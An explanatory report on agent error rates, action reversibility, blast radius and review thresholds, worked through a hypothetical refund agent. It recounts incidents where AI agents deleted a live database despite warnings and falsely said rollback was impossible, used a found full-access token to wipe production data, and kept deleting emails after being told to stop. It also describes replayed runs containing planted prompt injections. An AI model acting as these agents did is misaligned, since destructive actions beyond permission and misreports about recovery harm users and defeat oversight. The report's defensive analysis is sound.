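The revision also has a problem, which Ord had anticipated in a footnote to the 2025 paper. The curve combines many tasks, some harder per minute than others. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure in every minute and the other half carry 10%. In the first minute the average risk is 5.5%. By the thirtieth, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed and nearly all the remaining attempts are on easy tasks, so the average risk has fallen to about 1.5% even though the risk for each task has stayed the same.

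METR's curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β), known as log-logistic, where the slope β describes how quickly success falls with task length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if β is below 1, the same curve can come from tasks whose hazard falls, stays constant or rises. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases. A Weibull fit with k = 0.6 likewise shows only that the true k within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks of varied difficulty, each with a constant hazard, the fitted k was 0.53, which would have looked like a steeply falling hazard.

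Repeating each task shows how much tasks differ in difficulty, so an analyst can allow for it. If two attempts at the same task usually end the same way, the differences must be large. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. For nine of the ten strongest models in the newer data, the hazard appeared to rise. This rise disappeared when the analysis kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing, so the result is fragile.

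It also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, which usually can't be tested with ordinary benchmark results. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. The 48-step version of a problem began with the same 24 steps that made up the short version, so any difference in performance on those steps had to come from what surrounded them.

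In the first experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs (697 of 800) when the problem ended there, and in 72% (573 of 800) when the problem went on to 48 steps. Three further experiments found the same effect, and with another open model, gpt-oss-20b, the gap between 48-step and 96-step problems was 31.5 percentage points.

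For Qwen3-8B, the extra failures were concentrated just before the point where the short problem would have ended. In one experiment, the failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when they were the last steps and 13.4% when more followed. Most of the increase came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Asking for more steps made little difference to this model, but it appeared to worsen gpt-oss-20b's performance.

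These were arithmetic problems without tools, on two models well behind the best, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about refund tickets. But the result undermines any attempt to measure a per-action error rate on short tasks and compound it over the n actions of a long one, because the rate can change with the length of the task.

Zhao also split the long problem, giving the model the correct result of step 24 and having it do steps 25 to 48 as a new problem. Its error rate fell back to the level of a short problem. Mittal, by contrast, found that success fell faster with length when the agent could see less of its earlier history. The findings may differ because Zhao supplied an intermediate result known to be correct, while Mittal's agents had to rely on what they had carried forward themselves. This suggests starting the shop's agent afresh before the payment, with an order number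 and an amount that something other than the agent has confirmed.

### From 27 hours to 99%

The table extrapolates from METR's latest figure, a 50% horizon of 27 hours, to show how much the choice of curve matters. It applies a constant hazard, a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 (a value Zhao uses for illustration) and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
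|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 23 minutes |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 4.8 hours | 1.7 hours | 5 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.4 minutes |

The highest figure is about twice the lowest at 80% and about 17 times the lowest at 99%. None of the 99% figures is a measurement. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

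The horizon used as a starting point is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human completion times might lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error in those times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would affect their doubling rate much less.

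Suppose a refund ticket would take a person ten minutes and the shop's agent had a 27-hour horizon for this kind of work. The agent would fail on about 4 of the day's 1,000 tickets under a constant hazard, about 17 under the log-logistic curve, and about 32 under the Weibull curve. All three estimates assume that a horizon for software also applies to refunds, but METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

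## Which actions can be undone, and at what cost

At the assumed 3% rate, the shop's agent gets 300 actions wrong a day. Most of these mistakes cost little to correct, with the 30 wrong payments the main exception. The error rate the shop can accept therefore depends partly on whether it can undo the mistakes, and at what cost.

### What makes an action reversible

Whether a command can be undone depends on the command itself, the means of recovery, and who has to do the recovering. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, ask what the person or agent who acts could restore or offset, using the powers they already have, if the action succeeded as requested. Suppose the shop's agent overwrites a customer's address. The agent can restore the old address if it can read it in the order history, but it can't do so by itself if only a database administrator can open that history.

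Even an action as simple as closing a browser tab can be fully undone in some cases but not in others. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. The browsers' set-ups differed in other ways too, so these results aren't a fair comparison of the browsers.

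An undo command can work and still leave the harm in place. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, because reverting a file on one computer does not retract a release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data the call has already copied.

Agents can misjudge whether an action can be undone. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live database and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. The opposite mistake, believing that an irreversible action can be undone, would do more damage. The shop should therefore decide which actions are reversible before the agent starts work.

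### Severity, permission and compensation

A reversible action can still do serious harm. If an agent takes a shop's website offline for an hour, staff can restore it fully, but the shop has lost an hour of orders. Conversely, an agent can't recall a duplicate receipt it has emailed to a customer, but hardly anyone would mind getting one.

Whether an action is permitted is also separate from whether it can be undone. A refund that the shop owes is authorised but hard to reverse, while an agent that reads an order without permission changes nothing in the records. Waghmare and Sufi therefore add reversibility to limits on severity and permission rather than replacing them.

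Compensation is a second action that offsets the first without exactly restoring the earlier state. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. The idea comes from 1980s database research on "sagas", long transactions split into steps, each with a compensating step to run if a later step fails.

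Zhai and colleagues argue that better planning can't eliminate some recovery costs. Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, someone has to pay for the compensation. If the action was irreversible, the user can no longer get everything they asked for. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, it means that a better model may make fewer wrong payments but can't make a wrong payment cheaper to recover. To do that, the shop has to either change the agent's tools, for example by adding a way to cancel, or move the irreversible step to the end of the job.

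They also propose a "reversibility ratio", the share of an agent's available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. The ratio can be misleading, like an error rate averaged over all actions. If the refund agent had twenty tools and only the payment tool was irreversible, its ratio would be 95%, even though the agent uses that tool on every ticket.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. The examples from the shop are illustrations.

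| Class | What recovery requires | Example from the shop | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Looking up an order | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing an internal note with a saved earlier version | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Making a payment that the shop can still cancel for a known fee | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
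| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Making a payment that only the customer or a bank can return | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or offset the consequence | Emailing one customer's details to another | Never act alone |

R3 also includes any change to access rights, passwords or the availability of a service. If an action has several effects, the hardest one to reverse determines its class. An unclassified tool counts as R4.

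An action belongs in R1 only if someone has saved the earlier state in full, the agent can already restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Suppose the agent enters a wrong delivery address, but the log contains the old address and the agent has permission to edit the order. The first two conditions hold. If a courier has already collected the parcel, the third fails, and correcting the record won't bring the parcel back.

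### Classifying 536 real tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to a registry they built of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They put 62.1% of the tools in R0, 5.8% in R1, 3.4% in R2, 7.3% in R3 and 21.5% in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half are in R4, and fewer than a quarter are in R1 and R2, the two classes where recovery is easy. Each tool counts once, however often agents use it.

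Whoever runs the server can already label tools of this kind as, for example, "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for the 481 tools where a comparison was possible, and the result differed from the registry's class for 118 (24.5%). The labels implied a stricter class for 85 tools and a laxer one for 33. Ten tools labelled read-only were in R4 in the registry. No combination of labels can show that an action is compensable, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison differed. If an agent needed approval to use any tool in class R2 or above, relying on the labels would skip approval for 20 tools that require it under the registry's classes and demand it for 41 that don't.

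The registry isn't necessarily right where the two differ. Its entries are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of those 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Waghmare and Sufi say this comparison doesn't measure independent agreement or estimate accuracy.

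The mismatches varied widely by class. Sufi confirmed 28 of 34 sampled tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but only one of 31 in R1, and moved the other 30 to a higher class. This is partly because reviewers can make different assumptions about who might see a change. R1 is the highest class in which an agent may act before anyone is told, so the classification is least reliable where agents would have the most freedom to make changes. A shop that used the registry would have to check every R1 entry against its own systems.

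Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs by agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when different policies would have required approval. In 949 of the runs, the data the agent read contained hostile instructions planted as part of the benchmark. The simplest policy required approval before every change. Another used the five classes and added a guard. Once the agent had read any data, the guard classed every call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination was on an approved list.

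The guarded policy would have stopped all 29 of the attackers' actions that Waghmare and Sufi could trace, while the simple policy would have stopped 18. The guarded policy would have stopped the other 11 because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible leak. On the 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple policy. Nobody reran the agents, so the replay can't measure how much harm either policy would have prevented.

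In the ordinary retail conversations, which are closest to the shop's work, each policy asked for approval 776 times in 456 conversations. That is about 1.7 requests per conversation, or 1,700 a day for a shop with 1,000 tickets a day. Sorting actions into classes did not reduce requests by itself. But the replay gave the agent no budget for compensable actions, and such a budget is the part of the scheme most likely to reduce them.

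### Recovery within a spending limit

Setting a budget for compensable actions requires an estimate of what recovery costs. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) formally defines an action as reversible within a budget k if, whatever its outcome, the agent can return to the starting state at a cost of at most k.

The definition has a weak and a strong version. Each possible outcome has a lowest-cost successful recovery, and the weak budget is the highest of these costs. The strong budget is the most that a recovery plan could cost from any outcome, however badly the recovery goes. A low-cost recovery is therefore possible when the weak budget is low, but guaranteed only when the strong budget is low.

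In the paper's example, every step a shopping agent takes costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible within a budget of 1, because the agent can remove the item, or search again if it sold out before reaching the cart.

Placing the order is harder to undo. If the item has not shipped, the agent can cancel the order, search for the item and put it back in the cart, for a total of 3. If it has shipped, the agent has to return it first, which brings the total to 12, so the weak budget is 12. There is no strong budget, because the item can sell out each time the agent tries to put it back, and nothing limits how often that happens.

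Canonaco and colleagues leave out probabilities, so their method gives no expected cost. The difference between expected and worst-case cost matters for a business that handles thousands of similar cases. If each attempt to put the item back succeeded 90% of the time, searching and adding would cost 2/0.9, or about 2.2, on average, and undoing a shipped order would cost about 12.2, even though the worst case has no limit. The shop can plan its refunds around an average, but it would want a guaranteed limit on a rare loss that could close the business.

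The group tested the method on 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems. The method found a possible recovery for 900 actions, but a guaranteed limit on the cost for only 383 of them. Another 506 had a recovery that would eventually succeed but with no limit on its cost, and 504 of those came from a single problem. The method showed 158 actions to be irreversible and could not classify the remaining 813. The problems are puzzles, not business software, so we can infer little about real tools from these proportions. But the results do show that some actions can be undone only with no guaranteed limit on the cost.

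### Looking for an undo before acting

Some changes can be undone only with preparation, because they destroy the information needed to reverse them, such as the old contents of a record. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for running several agents at once, tools therefore have one part that saves whatever the undo will need, one that makes the change, and one that can restore the earlier state. Payments and external emails have no part for restoring the earlier state because they can't be reversed. The system holds them back until the agents ahead in the queue have committed their work, so that a conflict with those agents can't force the system to reverse them.

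*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets an agent make a change only if a program first finds a way to undo or compensate for it. For each tool, a person lists the tool that reverses or compensates for it. Before the agent makes a change, the program searches this list for a sequence of inverse actions and scores each step. In the sequences it approved, an exact inverse typically scored 1, an inverse that works only under some condition 0.99, and compensation between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on what is lost. An irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program refuses the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

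The group tried this with six models on three kinds of customer service from τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, but five of the six models did worse on retail tasks. One of them, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The program had blocked 150 of its attempts to return delivered goods, because a return has effects outside the shop's system. Customers are often entitled to a return, so a refund agent under this rule would be unable to do much of its job.

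It is also unclear whether the search for an undo caused the gains. In one test, Kang and colleagues removed so many entries from the list that the program refused nearly every change to an airline booking. The tested model's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, and the margins of error overlapped. Weak agents may simply do better when something stops them from changing bookings. The benchmark's scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the safety benefit is unknown. The shop has better reason to check a payment with a low reversibility score than to refuse it.

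### Cases where an undo falls short

A company can delete a message sent by mistake, but anyone who has read it still knows what it said. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. The rule is harder to apply when a notification is only a side effect, as when changing a booking automatically triggers an email. They classify these actions by whether the booking can be changed back, but acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. For refunds, R4 seems the safer class, because a customer told of a $200 refund may spend the money before the shop corrects the amount.

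Restoring a file from a saved copy can erase later work. In another of their experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed it, and the researchers then tried to remove only the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one, kept the later work when it was in a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

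The same thing happened in a database. Deleting a table that the agent had created restored the database's earlier state exactly, but also destroyed a row that someone had added in the meantime. An exact match with the earlier state is therefore a poor test of recovery. The shop's agent should reverse a record change only if the record still holds the value that the agent wrote. Waghmare and Sufi tried an undo with this condition, and it left later corrections in place.

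A refund is harder to place in a single class. *CoAgent* classes all payments as unrecoverable. Zhai and colleagues count a settled payment as irreversible, as do Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) in *Task-State Governance*, which describes a system that lets users supervise agents working in ordinary apps. Before settlement, the shop can still cancel the payment for a known fee, so the payment is compensable. After settlement, the shop has to ask the recipient or a bank for the money, which is R3 at best, and the loss is permanent if the recipient has disappeared. Even when the shop recovers the money, this can hurt a customer who has already used it to pay a bill.

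The system built by Yang and colleagues shows users which steps it can and can't restore, so that they don't expect too much from an undo button. In tests, it restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials. Two ordinary agents, which had no restore function, did so in 0 of 3 and 0 of 5. The samples are very small, but the system's two failures are a reason not to assume that a recovery feature will work as designed.

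If the agent's password allows it to delete both the orders and last night's backup of them, one wrong command can remove both, and the backup then fails the first condition for restoration. This is a particular danger with database deletions. Under the rules that Waghmare and Sufi propose, a system has to confirm that the backup exists before the agent acts, and otherwise put the action in the stricter class. Their software checks for this confirmation but does not make or test the backup. The shop would have to keep the backup where the agent can't reach it and practise restoring from it.

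### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of how often agents take irreversible actions. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API and had Claude classify each one from its context. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

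The 0.8% is far below the 21.5% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi put in R4, but they counted tools while Anthropic counted uses. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files dozens of times in a session, and each edit adds to the total. Claude also saw each call in isolation and could not tell real actions from tests. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. The 0.8% therefore describes a mix of work dominated by coding, and a single deployment can be very different, as with the refund agent, where one in ten actions is a payment.

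About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement, so the 73% is probably too high. Both percentages cover all the calls, so they don't show how many of the irreversible ones a person saw first.

Rare actions can account for most of the losses. If all actions are equally likely to be wrong, the irreversible 0.8% cause half of the total loss when an irreversible error costs 124 times as much as any other error (0.992/0.008 = 124). Ordinary errors can exceed this ratio. For example, a mistaken $80 payment that can't be recovered costs 160 times as much as a record error that costs 50 cents to correct.

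Suppose a wrong look-up costs the shop 10 cents, a wrong record change $2 and a wrong payment $80. The day's 210 wrong look-ups then cost $21, the 60 wrong record changes cost $120 and the 30 wrong payments cost $2,400. Payments are a tenth of the agent's actions but cause about 94% of the loss.

Even when few actions are irreversible, a longer task is more likely to include one, just as it is more likely to include an error. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, 55% of tasks with a hundred actions would include at least one, but they probably cluster in certain jobs.

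### A cancellation window for refunds

The shop can make its payments easier to undo by holding each one for a while before sending it. Suppose staff catch half of the wrong payments during this window and cancel them at a cost of $4 each, mostly in working time. The other half still cost $80 each. The expected loss per wrong payment is 0.5 × $4 + 0.5 × $80 = $42, and the daily loss from 30 wrong payments falls from $2,400 to $1,260. The agent makes as many mistakes as before, but because the average mistake costs less, the shop can tolerate a higher error rate.

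If staff catch a share c of the errors, the expected loss per error is c × $4 + (1 − c) × $80. The value of the window depends almost entirely on c, which depends on how quickly somebody notices the error. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, warns that noticing an agent's error might take hours or days. Suppose the shop notices half of its wrong payments within a day, and the remaining ones are equally likely to be noticed in every hour.

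| Length of window | Wrong payments caught | Expected loss per wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6% | $76 |
| 1 day | 50% | $42 |
| 2 days | 75% | $23 |

A two-hour window is almost useless when errors are found this slowly. The shop could lengthen the window, or find errors sooner by comparing each payment with the original order while the money is on hold.

Holding payments also makes every honest customer wait. A one-day hold saves the shop $1,140 a day across 1,000 payments, so it is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than $1.14 per payment in complaints and lost business. The shop can still lose up to $80 on any single payment, because a wrong payment goes out if nobody notices it in time.

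## How far the damage from one action can spread

A wrong payment costs the shop at most $80 only because the agent pays one customer at a time. Suppose the shop adds a batch tool that refunds a list of customers in one call, for use when a product is faulty. If the agent uses it to refund $80 each to 500 customers the shop owes nothing, that one action risks $40,000. The agent is as accurate as before, and each refund is just as hard to recover.

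Blast radius is how many people, records or systems one wrong action can affect before someone stops it. It depends first on the agent's permissions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that blast radius follows from what an agent is able to do, and that a warning in its prompt doesn't remove any of those abilities. An agent can also act through other agents, so *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) counts the actions of any agent it can influence. A refund agent without the batch tool still has a wide reach if it can ask an accounts agent to run a batch.

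The damage also grows with the number of people who depend on the affected system and the time before someone steps in. Suppose the agent edits the returns policy so that every later refund is $80 too high. At 1,000 refunds a day, this one edit costs the shop about $1,700 if someone corrects it after half an hour, and $80,000 if nobody notices for a day.

### Blast radius and reversibility

An action with a wide blast radius can be easy to undo, and one that affects a single person can be permanent.

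| | Reversible | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Changing the internal note on one order, with the old text saved | Emailing one customer's address to a stranger |
| Wide | Putting 5,000 open orders on hold for a minute, with their old status saved | Emailing every customer's address to the whole mailing list |

The reversibility classes in the previous section put a refund to one customer and a refund to 500 in the same class, so the shop has to record separately how far the damage can spread. Wider damage can still take longer to undo. A program can restore 5,000 order statuses in seconds, but if asking one customer to return money takes ten minutes, asking 500 takes about 83 hours.

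### Three incidents and the permissions behind them

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers rely on. Railway, which hosted the database, has confirmed the central facts. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The command took effect immediately, although the same deletion through Railway's dashboard would have been delayed by 48 hours.

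Other details come only from the owner's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Crane reports that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, that it was doing a routine job in a test environment, and that the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were.

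Crane also reported that the backups were gone, leaving only a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a 27 April post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

The two sides disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. In either case, the token's permissions determined the size of the loss. If the token could only change domains, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

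In the Replit deletion described in the previous section, the agent had permission to access live data directly. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), but the figures for the loss are Lemkin's. SaaStr reports that the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles after receiving eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything.

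Lemkin's team had not realised that development and the live app shared a database. Replit has since separated them. According to its documentation, the agent now can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database can still reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but the user has to approve them first.

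Almost everything known about the third case comes from posts by the agent's owner, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. In February 2026, she connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the session, and the instruction to wait was lost in the process.

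The agent then began deleting emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue ordering it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Accounts of the damage vary. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, while a speaker quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) said Yue lost her entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

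Yue's agent had permission to delete anything in the inbox, but it only needed permission to read emails to suggest which ones to delete. With read-only access, it could not have deleted any emails, even if it had lost the same instruction.

All three owners report they had given the agent written instructions against this kind of action. Clear instructions can make harmful actions rarer, as Qu and colleagues found with coding agents, but they don't reduce the largest possible loss if the agent's permissions still allow those actions.

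### Why the average loss misleads

The shop's 30 wrong payments a day cost $2,400, or $16,800 a week. If the agent also runs one wrong batch that week, the total rises to $56,800. The batch is one of 211 errors and causes 70% of the loss. The average loss per error is $269, which is more than three times the cost of an ordinary wrong payment but less than 1% of the cost of the batch.

Averages over time have the same problem. If the agent runs one batch a month, gets 3% of batches wrong, and each bad batch loses $40,000, the expected loss is 12 × 0.03 × $40,000 = $14,400 a year. But in about 69% of years the shop loses nothing, and in the others it loses at least $40,000. Knowing that the annual average is affordable doesn't help a shop that can't absorb $40,000 at once.

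Rare large losses are also easy to miss in a trial. An agent that makes no errors on individual payments but has a 6% chance each day of sending a wrong batch loses $2,400 a day on average, the same as the refund agent. A one-week trial of this agent would show no loss about 65% of the time, and the shop would probably conclude that it was safer than the refund agent. The batch tool therefore needs its own, much lower tolerable error rate, which is derived in the next section.

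### When many copies fail together

Many small actions can also cause a large loss if they go wrong for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose a courier changes its delivery date format and the refund agent starts to read delivered parcels as lost. Dividing the tickets among ten copies of the agent wouldn't help, because all ten would make the same mistake.

If each of the day's 1,000 payments had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the shop would make roughly 20 to 40 wrong payments on 19 days out of 20. If errors instead came only from a trigger that appears one day in ten and spoils 300 payments, the average would still be 30 a day, but the shop would lose nothing on nine days out of ten and $24,000 on the other.

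A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the benefit of using more agents. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always fail together, then N agents are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ by having ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to quiz questions. The correlation was 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%).

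Adding more copies made no difference, even with 40. As the number of agents, N, grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, which is about 1.43 here. Different small models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them are worth about 2.2 independent agents. The questions concern popular misconceptions, which may inflate these correlations, and the correlation for refund tickets could be much lower.

But even a low correlation matters when there are many actions. With a ρ of 0.01, the shop's 1,000 payments are statistically equivalent to about 91 independent ones. The shop still averages 30 wrong payments a day, but the typical daily variation around that average rises from about 5 to about 18.

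The shop could run models from several providers, but those models share some weaknesses. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes this to overlapping training data and similar designs and training methods. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

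*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Shared errors can also build on each other. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) examines financial markets where agents all respond to a state they have jointly changed. Adding more agents doesn't average out their shared errors, which can compound over time. Something similar could happen at the shop if one copy recorded a wrong delivery status and the others relied on it.

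### Limits on the largest loss

The shop can limit its largest loss without making the agent more accurate. It can narrow the agent's credentials, cap its spending, limit how fast it acts, or have it carry out large jobs in stages. The table applies each of these to the refund agent, assuming every refund is $80.

| Limit | Largest loss it allows | Honest work it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials, with no batch tool | $80 per call, but any number of calls | Genuine batches, which staff have to run |
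| Spending cap of $5,000 an hour | $5,000 an hour | Refunds after the 62nd in an hour |
| Rate limit of 60 refunds an hour | $4,800 an hour | Refunds after the 60th in an hour |
| Staged batch, starting with 10 customers | $800 before the first check | The other 490 refunds, until someone has checked |

Limits on an agent's actions work because a program outside the model enforces them. The agent can still get 3% of its payments wrong, or misread every ticket, but a payment system with a limit of 60 refunds an hour rejects the 61st regardless of why the agent sent it.

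Agents often have far wider credentials than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. The agent needs two read-only tools, but a common type of token gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes, and lets it use them on every project the user can access.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends restricting the details of each tool call as well as which tools an agent can use. For instance, the shop's payment tool could send money only to the card that paid for the order, and no more than the order cost. This would prevent some wrong payments altogether, such as those to strangers.

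Removing the batch tool isn't enough, because an agent stuck in a loop could send 500 single refunds within minutes. With a limit of 60 an hour, those refunds would take more than eight hours. If staff noticed after two hours, the shop would have lost at most $9,600. A rate limit only slows the losses, so it's useful only if someone is watching and can stop the agent. It also can't prevent a single destructive call like the one that deleted the PocketOS database. Railway responded to that incident by extending the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by software.

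The period a spending cap covers also matters. The shop pays out $80,000 on a normal day, so a daily cap would have to be higher than that. A wrong $40,000 batch sent in the morning would fit under it, but the hourly cap of $5,000 would block the batch. Because copies of an agent can fail together, they need to share one cap. Ten copies with separate caps of $5,000 could lose $50,000 in an hour.

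Staged execution works only if the first stage reveals the error. If all 500 entries on a customer list are wrong, checking the first ten will show it. If only 5% are wrong, a random sample of ten will miss them all about 60% of the time. Yue's test inbox was also a first stage, but it didn't reveal the problem because it was too small to trigger the compression that later removed her instruction.

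Each type of limit misses something, so *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes nesting them, with restrictions on files and network access inside rate limits, and rate limits inside a budget cap.

### What the limits cost in usefulness

Tighter limits also make an agent less useful. On a busy day with 2,000 tickets, a limit of 60 refunds an hour would let the agent pay 1,440 customers and leave 560 waiting. Raising the limit to 100 an hour would let it pay everyone the same day if the tickets arrived evenly, but would also raise the largest hourly loss from $4,800 to $8,000. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging a restriction by the attacks it prevents, how often it refuses legitimate actions, and how much delay and work it causes for users.

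People can also remove a limit because it is inconvenient. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user accepted the reasons for separating the live and development databases but found it annoying when building an app quickly. Another user suggested connecting the live app to the development database. This would save the extra work but put live data back in a database that the agent can change.

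## How to derive a tolerable error rate from the cost of errors

The tolerable error rate is the highest failure rate at which an agent may take a given kind of action without review. It should be lower for a $40,000 batch of refunds than for a single $80 payment. To calculate how much lower, the shop needs to know what a review costs and how many mistakes the reviewer would catch.

### Acting alone or asking first

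Let p be the probability that an action is wrong and L the loss if it is. When the agent acts alone, the expected loss is pL. When a person reviews the action first, the shop pays the cost of the review, C, whether or not anything is wrong. If the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, the shop still loses L on the ones that get through, which adds p(1 − c)L. Acting alone is therefore cheaper when

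pL < C + p(1 − c)L

Subtracting p(1 − c)L from both sides leaves pcL < C, which gives

p < C / (cL)

In other words, a review is worth paying for only if the loss it prevents, pcL, is greater than its cost.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, calculates the cost of review by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly wage. If the shop's staff earn $30 an hour and need four minutes to check a payment, each review costs $2. The table uses that cost for every action.

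| Action | Loss if wrong | Tolerable error rate if the reviewer catches everything | Tolerable error rate if the reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment sent at once | $80 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Payment held for a day | $42 | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Batch of 500 refunds | $40,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% |

At the assumed error rate of 3%, every payment that is sent immediately is worth reviewing if the reviewer makes no mistakes. The reviews cost $2,000 a day and prevent $2,400 of losses. If the shop holds payments for a day, the expected loss falls from $2.40 to $1.26 per payment, which is less than the $2 cost of a review.

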